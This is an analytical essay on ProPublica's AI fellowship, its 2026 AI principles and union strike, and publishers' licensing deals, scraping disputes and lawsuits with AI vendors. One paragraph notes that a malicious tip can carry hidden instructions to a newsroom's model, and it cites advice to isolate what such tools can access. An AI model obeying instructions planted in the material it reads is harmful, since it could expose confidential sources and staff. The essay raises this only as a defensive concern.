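ProPublica's best-known AI project deals with tips from the public, which are some of the most sensitive material a newsroom has. In 2025, ProPublica joined the AI Collaborative and Fellowship programme of the Lenfest Institute, a Philadelphia nonprofit that supports local journalism. ProPublica originally planned to hire one engineer for two years to explore how machine learning might help its engagement reporters, who gather leads and evidence from the public.

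In September 2025, ProPublica announced its first two AI engineering fellows, Dana Chiueh and Aaron Brezel. Chiueh had been a fellow in the same programme at the Minnesota Star Tribune and had developed Tipbot, a tool that automates gathering missing information from people who submit tips. Brezel had been lead software engineer at the Brown Institute for Media Innovation and, before that, had built software for reporters at the Washington Post. The Lenfest Institute and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy that funds AI projects, paid for the fellowships. Microsoft and OpenAI support the wider programme.

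According to the Lenfest Institute's *Lenfest AI Fellow spotlight* (2026), Chiueh's main task is to find out whether AI can help ProPublica sort its tips, decide which to pursue when information is missing, and keep up relationships with the many people who write in. She is also working on internal tools for reporters. She told the institute that using LLMs "should only reinforce the argument for having more journalists on the ground". ProPublica has said less about Brezel's work. It hired its fellows to help with both engagement and news applications, so he presumably works on the applications.

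Under the 2024 rule, tips shouldn't go to a hosted service, because few are public and some could get the sender fired. A local model would deal with that problem but not with prompt injection, because a malicious tip can carry hidden instructions to a model in ProPublica's own office as easily as to one in OpenAI's data centre. In July 2026, Shelton still called prompt injection unsolved and advised newsrooms to isolate what these tools can access.

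Some people also objected to the programme's backers. The Objective's *Workers at nation’s largest investigative newsroom, ProPublica, go on strike* (2026) links the union's growing concern about AI partly to ProPublica joining the many newsrooms that have some involvement with OpenAI, citing the Lenfest programme as an example.

Werdmuller defended the programme in September 2026, two months after leaving ProPublica, when OpenAI doubled its support. In *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* (Werdmuller, 2026), he said it was no longer his place to judge how the work had gone, but that he had "no regrets". He wrote that ProPublica hadn't needed to use any particular vendor or approach, and that nobody had asked it to do anything that would compromise the safety of the newsroom or its community. He thought the greatest benefit was that newsrooms were learning to share their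 methods and code, and that this probably mattered more than any use of the technology.

He was in a good position to know whether anyone had pressed ProPublica to use OpenAI's products. He also hired the fellows, so he has a stake in the programme's reputation. His account answers the worry that OpenAI was paying to gain a customer or access to data. It is also consistent with his July warning about vendors' security, because a newsroom can accept an AI company's support for a programme without sending it any documents.

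It is a weaker answer to the worry about influence. AI companies benefit when respected newsrooms get used to AI, whichever vendor they choose, and the programme pays engineers to look for uses of AI rather than the best way to handle tips. ProPublica may also want to investigate OpenAI or Microsoft. Its *Code of Ethics* requires it to disclose when the subject of a story is also a donor, but it is less clear whether this rule covers a company that supports a programme run by somebody else. The simplest solution would be to mention the connection in any such story anyway.

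### ProPublica's principles and the strike

ProPublica published its principles on AI in March 2026. Under them, its journalists are responsible for everything it publishes, and staff must review any work done with AI and treat AI-generated material like an unverified source. ProPublica promises to tell readers when AI has played a meaningful role in reporting a story, and not to use AI images, audio or video in ways that could mislead them. Staff may send sensitive information only through "secure, trusted systems", and should take care not to put confidential source documents into public AI tools.

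ProPublica's principles are looser than Werdmuller's own views in two ways. His 2024 rule was to keep everything that wasn't public off hosted services, but under the principles a hosted model with a strict enough contract might count as a secure, trusted system. He had also written that he would never let generative AI produce anything that left the organisation. The principles seem to allow AI-generated text that a journalist has checked, although they rule out using AI to replace reporters' reporting, analysis and judgment.

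The ProPublica Guild, which represents about 150 journalists and business staff, objected mainly to what the rules left out and how management had introduced them. The Guild had been negotiating its first contract since December 2023. Mark Olalde, an environment reporter on its bargaining committee, told Poynter (2026) that the policies offered no job protections and gave workers no say, which he called "a glaring hole". He wanted members to be able to refuse an AI tool without punishment if they believed in good faith that it would introduce errors, slow them down or break the company's own ethical guidelines. The Guild also wanted a ban on layoffs caused by AI, and a right for members to consent and be compensated before ProPublica sold their work for AI training.

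On April 6, 2026, the union filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law in most private workplaces. The union accused ProPublica of imposing its AI policy without bargaining. Management said it had sent the principles to the bargaining committee before publication and that "they offered no meaningful edits". Olalde replied that the union had no real chance to change or bargain over them. Both accounts could be true, since management could have shown the union the finished principles without negotiating over them.

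Two days later, Guild members walked out for 24 hours and picketed in New York, Chicago and Washington. They had authorised the strike in March with a 92% yes vote on 99% turnout, according to NewsGuild's *ON STRIKE*. The Objective called it the first American work stoppage to be partly about generative AI. Pay, layoffs and protection from unfair dismissal were also in dispute.

Management replied that it was too early to commit itself. A spokesperson told TheWrap that "rather than make promises we can't responsibly keep", ProPublica was exploring how AI could make more room for investigative reporting, and that it had never laid anyone off (*ProPublica Union Launches 24-Hour Walkout After AI Talks Stymie Contract Negotiations*). Tyson Evans, its chief product and brand officer, told the Associated Press that it would be a mistake to "freeze editorial decisions" in a contract lasting years.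 Bauder (2026) reports in *More complex by the day* that ProPublica had offered larger severance payments if anyone lost their job because of AI.

Evans's argument is reasonable for rules about particular tools, which could be out of date within months, but it works less well for layoffs. A copy editor would most need a promise not to be replaced with software when the software improves. The Guild's unit chair, Agnel Philip, said in CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) that ProPublica had been conservative with AI so far, and that members wanted "a seat at that table".

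On July 31, 2026, the ProPublica Guild ratified a four-year contract that requires ProPublica to maintain an AI policy, with commitments to transparency and to human involvement in implementing AI tools. It also creates a committee that gives union members a say on technology. The summary in NewsGuild's *ProPublica Guild wins first contract on third anniversary of its union recognition* lists neither a ban on AI layoffs nor a right to refuse a tool, and a union would normally advertise either. Anyone who loses a job will go on a 14-month recall list and get priority for openings. The contract does require just cause for discipline, so a reporter disciplined for refusing an AI tool can at least argue that ProPublica had none.

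ProPublica thus kept most of the flexibility that Evans had asked for. The contract requires it to have a policy but apparently leaves most of the details open, unlike the Current Affairs contract, which limits what AI may do. The committee's influence will depend on whether management has to follow its advice. NLRB's *Pro Publica* (2026) still listed the complaint to the labor board as open in July, before the contract. Unions often withdraw such complaints after reaching a deal.

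Werdmuller appears to have commented publicly on the dispute only once, a day or two after he left. He said he had taken no part in the bargaining and had kept quiet for fear of interfering with it. He was "very glad everyone got there" and thought every worker deserved a good union. He didn't discuss the AI terms, and nothing he wrote suggests he shared management's objection to putting guarantees in a contract.

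## Sales pitches, licensing deals and scraping

Werdmuller described an AI session at the Online News Association's conference in August 2023 as "more of a Microsoft sales event than a true discussion". In an essay published that month, he compared the AI vendors courting news publishers to the travelling salesman in *The Music Man*, who sells a town band instruments and plans to leave before he has to give any lessons. He wrote that the vendors had billions of dollars of investment to justify, but that their hard sell felt like kicking an industry that was already struggling.

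He had four complaints:

- Vendors called their products "AI", which made people think of film robots. He thought a modern upgrade to Clippy, the animated paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office, was nearer the truth.
- They told publishers that they were late, to make them afraid of missing out, although most industries weren't yet using these products widely.
- They had little to say in public about bias, which could affect how newsrooms reported stories.
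- They wanted newsrooms to think about what AI could do for them, and not about how to cover its effects on society.

The Clippy comparison has aged as badly as the one with autocomplete, but the advice to ignore the rush looks better. According to Cronkite School's *A Field Report*, building with AI has become so cheap that small teams can now make their own tools quickly. A newsroom that waited two years therefore probably lost little. The complaint about coverage matters more than it did in 2023, because vendors now pay many of the publishers that report on them. That is a good reason to disclose the payments, though it doesn't show that anyone has softened a story.

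### What a licensing deal buys

A licensing deal can cover training, retrieval or both. In training, the vendor adds a copy of an article to a huge collection of text and uses that text to adjust the numbers inside the model. The model doesn't look up the article when it later answers a question, and the vendor can't easily remove the article's influence. In retrieval, the software searches for relevant articles when a user asks something and gives their text to the model, which writes an answer from them, often with links. A model that finished training in the spring needs retrieval to report last night's election result. Retrieval therefore creates a continuing demand for new articles, and the vendor can count each use and pay for it.

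Contracts don't always separate displaying articles from training on them. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) describes a deal that lets OpenAI display articles from the Wall Street Journal, the Sun and other News Corp titles in answers to users. OpenAI may also use current and archived articles "to enhance its products", a phrase broad enough to include training.

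Jon Roberts, chief innovation officer at the magazine publisher People Inc., explains in Digiday's *People Inc.'s Jon Roberts on the AI licensing boom* how AI companies pay for its content. The contracts with OpenAI and Meta run for several years and allow some AI training, and the two companies pay a flat fee for access to everything the contracts cover. Microsoft instead pays each time its marketplace supplies a People Inc. article.

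### What vendors want from publishers

News Corp signed a deal with OpenAI in May 2024. That month, Werdmuller shared *The Fatal Flaw in Publishers' OpenAI Deals* in a link post and quoted the article's warning that it was too early for such deals. He wrote that nobody was coming to save the news industry, "and certainly not the AI vendors". In his view, the vendors just wanted training data, had no vested interest in publishers' survival, and didn't value an article more because someone had checked its facts.

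Robert Thomson, News Corp's chief executive, had called OpenAI's leaders principled partners who understood the social significance of journalism. He made a more useful argument in October 2025, when he said that AI vendors need a supply of fresh news because AI is "retrospective", as Digiday's *News Corp explores multi-LLM licensing playbook* reports.

Events have supported Thomson's view on training data. *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026) reports that Rob Kelly, who has logged the 99 deals, finds that training is becoming a less common part of them. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026), citing Adweek, reports that Anthropic first paid a digital news publisher just before the American midterm elections of November 2026. The company bought polling data from the Associated Press that an archive of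 old articles could not have supplied, and its chatbot Claude gave the data to users on election night.

Werdmuller's point about survival is stronger. A vendor needs somebody to report the election, but it doesn't need any particular newspaper. Madhav Chinnappa, who worked at Google for over a decade, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appeared to be signing one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Each vendor also benefits when a rival pays to keep a newsroom open, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

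Later that summer, Werdmuller welcomed an offer from Perplexity, an AI search company that publishers had accused of plagiarism. The company said it would give publishers a share of advertising revenue when it used their work in an answer. Its first partners included Time, Der Spiegel and the nonprofit Texas Tribune. "Now we're talking," Werdmuller wrote. He imagined any publisher being able to sign up and earn money as a source, and called the programme "a really good precedent", though he wasn't sure whether people with free WordPress blogs would get any of the money.

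The two posts give consistent advice. A publisher that sells its archive for a lump sum has little left to bargain with, whereas one that earns a share of each answer gets paid for as long as the vendor uses its work. But the posts conflict on what vendors want. Perplexity was offering to pay for retrieval only a couple of months after Werdmuller had written that everything except training data was irrelevant to vendors. A share of advertising revenue is also worth little if the advertising earns little. Despite the programme, publishers had brought about six cases against Perplexity by June 2026, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026).

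### Scraping

Vendors collect articles with crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically. A site's owner can post a text file, robots.txt, that lists which crawlers should keep out of which pages. The file can't block crawlers that ignore it, and Werdmuller called it "a handshake agreement at best".

Werdmuller was commenting on Robb Knight's discovery that Perplexity loaded pages without identifying itself and from internet addresses outside its published range. Knight therefore couldn't recognise its visits and block them. Werdmuller guessed that Perplexity was trying to avoid blocks when it fetched pages to answer a user's question, but he thought this was no excuse. He concluded that only laws with real consequences would restrain such companies.

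He objects mainly to training, because vendors copy work into their collections without a licence and without telling the author, who is often "living on a shoestring" while the vendor stands to make a fortune. He was less sure about retrieval, where software fetches a page because someone has just asked a question. The software is then acting for a person, and he wondered whether that made it a kind of browser. If so, he wrote, "we should just let it through".

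The comparison with a browser leaves out how publishers make money. A browser shows the reader the page, with its advertisements and donation request, while a chatbot may show a summary instead. Only a third of people say they consistently click through to the sources of AI search answers, according to the Reuters Institute. Retrieval may well do more damage than training to a publisher that depends on visits.

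The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, takes almost the opposite position in law. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, describes a brief in which the foundation argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. The foundation argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. Werdmuller was writing about consent and fairness, not American copyright law, so both could be right.

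It has also become harder to tell who a crawler is working for. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) explains that companies such as Exa and Parallel crawl the web and sell what they find to AI developers. A Financial Times executive said that one trial account had used 700,000 IP addresses to try to open about a million articles in eight hours, far more than a person could read.

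Werdmuller supports tools that let publishers refuse AI crawlers. In 2024 he praised a button from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, which blocks known AI crawlers in one click. He liked that it made blocking a question of principle instead of technical skill. Unlike robots.txt, Cloudflare's system can turn a crawler away. People Inc. lets in only 38 of the tens of thousands of bots that try its sites each day, according to Pachal. Its chief executive, Neil Vogel, said that blocking "brought almost everyone to the table". Blocking tools have therefore given publishers more power than Werdmuller's remark about the law allowed for, although a crawler with 700,000 addresses can still look like many ordinary readers.

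Werdmuller opposes measures against scraping that also get in the way of human readers. When the technology site 404 Media required readers to register, partly to keep scrapers out, he thought the requirement was bad for everyone, and he objected to paywalls and CAPTCHAs for the same reason. This view was easier to hold at ProPublica, which relies on donations and publishes its stories for free, than at a newspaper that depends on subscriptions.

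### What the deals have paid

News Corp has done better from AI licensing than almost any other publisher. Its OpenAI contract is reportedly worth $250 million over five years. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that News Corp's three-year contract with Meta is worth up to $50 million a year. If OpenAI pays in equal instalments, the two deals bring in as much as $100 million a year, or about 1% of News Corp's annual revenue, based on the $2.28 billion it took in last quarter. Supplying existing articles costs little, though, so the deals matter more to its profits than to its revenue.

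People Inc. reported $52.7 million in "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors. That total includes revenue from older kinds of business as well as AI licensing, so it is an upper limit on what AI companies paid.

Smaller publishers have gained much less from licensing. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent Australian publisher Man of Many, said that anyone who expects licensing to save publishers is "absolutely kidding themselves", in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026). He admired News Corp's deal but thought other publishers were mistaking an exception for the norm. According to Aspen Digital's *Issue 2* (2026), publishers around the world largely expect some income from AI deals, but not enough to change their business.

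Usage-based payment was supposed to open the market to everyone, but a local newsroom with a few thousand readers almost certainly won't earn enough from it to pay for one reporter. Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express, has a usage-based deal with Amazon, and in July 2026 Cloudflare switched from charging for each crawl to paying publishers when their work contributes to an answer. Roberts has floated a price of $15 for every thousand times an AI system reads a publisher's content. At that price, an article archive would need five million reads a year to pay for a reporter who costs $75,000. Exa sells the full text of a thousand pages for $1, and even if it passed all of that on to the publisher, the archive would need 75 million reads. A large publisher might reach these numbers.

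Publishers are losing visitors whether or not they sign licensing deals. Search traffic to publishers fell by a third in 2025, and news executives expected it to fall by another 43% within three years, according to AI News Dashboard's summary of a Reuters Institute survey. Much of the blame goes to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Licensing money from OpenAI doesn't bring those readers back, and the first AI deals that Google announced with publishers, in December 2025, didn't mention licensing.

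The market may also be closing to newcomers. Pachal reported in October 2026 that the big agreements seemed to be slowing down, and one publishing executive said that talks had nearly stopped. Since then, Condé Nast's deal with Meta has become public, and the Associated Press announced in *AP news is now available through Siri AI* (2026) that it had agreed to supply news to Apple's assistant. Vendors evidently still want to buy, at least from famous magazines and a global news agency. This roughly fits Werdmuller's warning, although he was wrong about what they would buy.

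### The lawsuits

Werdmuller wanted legal rules, but American courts haven't yet settled them for news. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and by June 2026 publishers and others had filed about a dozen claims against the company. The Times and the other plaintiffs assert rights in 10.8 million works. In October 2026 they argued that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The federal government supports the fair use defense for training, as Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports. The judge had not ruled as of early November.

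If the court decides that training is fair use but retrieval isn't, vendors will have no legal need to pay for training, but publishers will keep the retrieval market, which is growing. If it allows both, publishers will mostly be selling convenience. Roberts already describes his flat-fee deals partly as a faster and more direct way to get articles than crawling.

Suing can also be a way of negotiating. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement, and Thomson calls News Corp's approach "woo and sue". But suing takes money and patience. The Times reported $4 million in AI litigation costs in the results it published that November. Raw Story (2026), a much smaller publisher, reported that an appeals court revived its own case against OpenAI on December 4, after a lower court had dismissed it. Raw Story can now pursue its claim but hasn't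 won it.

### Why publishers sign anyway

Jim VandeHei, chief executive of the news company Axios, told CJR that if the price of a deal with OpenAI seems fair, "you say yes". He doesn't need to believe that OpenAI cares about journalism to hold this view. Refusing achieves little for a publisher whose articles are probably in the training data already. These contracts are also usually non-exclusive, so signing one doesn't rule out others.

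Some publishers get technology as well as money. According to OpenAI's *how news organizations are using ai*, Le Monde put its translation style guide into OpenAI's models to speed up its English edition and says this freed its journalists for reporting. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its customer's experience favorably, but translation with human checks is a plausible benefit.

This contradicts Werdmuller less than it seems to. In May 2024 he wrote about what vendors want, and he didn't tell publishers to turn down a fair price. His warning applies to a publisher that starts to depend on the money. News Corp's five-year deal with OpenAI ends in about 2029, and it will then have to renew with a company that may have a court ruling in its favour and other suppliers to choose from.

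### Few experiments with the business itself

Werdmuller returned to the subject of the news business in October 2026, when he read the News + AI Field Report, by Djordje Padejski of Arizona State University's Cronkite School. Padejski catalogued 160 AI projects that 101 news organisations had launched between late 2022 and the end of 2025. Most sped up routine work such as transcription, translation and summaries. Many of the people he interviewed in newsrooms worried about traffic and revenue, but relatively few newsrooms had built anything to address those problems.

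Werdmuller put the share of business projects at 20%, or about 32 of the 160, in *A landmark study of AI in newsrooms* (2026). More than half of those, and every fundraising project, came from newsrooms in the AI programmes of the American Journalism Project, which funds local nonprofit news. That leaves at most about 15 business projects from all other newsrooms. He suspected that newsrooms treat all technology this way and stick to editorial work, where they are comfortable. He noted that the product teams that might run business experiments often have no authority over the business model, and asked whether newsrooms need outside support to try them.

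The catalogue can't quite prove this striking pattern, because Padejski could count only what newsrooms had made public. A newspaper will readily announce a tool that reads council minutes but has good reason to keep quiet about one that predicts which subscribers are about to cancel. The grants are also ambiguous evidence, since they may show either that newsrooms need help to experiment with revenue or that this funder prefers applicants who want to.

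Some of that help came from OpenAI, which gave $5 million to back the American Journalism Project's AI studio, according to Briefly's *The American Journalism Project's new "field guide" vets AI vendors*. OpenAI also supports the Lenfest fellowships. This suggests that vendors care about more than training data. But the $5 million is a tenth of what OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp in a year, so publishers probably can't rely much on such support.

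### Chatbots on news sites

Werdmuller was scathing about chatbots on news sites, a popular kind of experiment. He thinks they let a newsroom say it is trying AI without meeting any core need of its readers. People who like chatbots already use one for all their information, he argued, so they have no reason to learn a separate one for each newspaper. He allowed that tools that give subscribers a deeper search of the archive might be an exception.

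Another reason for caution, according to Padejski, is that chatbots and AI summaries for readers have proved far more vulnerable to errors and embarrassment than tools used inside the newsroom. Some publishers disagree. ProRata, which builds AI search boxes for publishers' sites, told the Reuters Institute that more than 150 titles now use one. The box draws its answers from articles licensed from many publishers and shows an advertisement. ProRata pays half of the revenue to the publishers whose work went into the answer. Annelies Jansen, ProRata's chief business officer, said publishers would rather keep curious readers on their own sites than send them to ChatGPT.

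That explains why publishers want the box, but 150 installations show only that they are willing to try it. To test Werdmuller's claim, a publisher would need to report how many visitors ask a question and how many come back to ask another. Without those figures, his argument is a reasonable guess about visitors' habits. It is probably right for general questions about the news, where a site's own chatbot offers little that ChatGPT doesn't.

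This argument is weaker for narrow tools built on information that other chatbots lack. Padejski found a few newsrooms helping people with property taxes, evictions and restaurant inspections. A tenant with an eviction notice needs the right local answer and won't mind using an unfamiliar chat box. Werdmuller's exception for archives is based on much the same reasoning, because a newspaper's archive may also hold information that a general chatbot can't find.

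His view also creates a difficulty he didn't discuss. If readers are going to ask ChatGPT or Claude their questions, newsrooms have to reach them there, on terms that OpenAI or Anthropic sets. He had warned in 2024 that such companies have no stake in newsrooms' survival. In October he called for deeper experiments with how newsrooms do business, but he didn't specify any.
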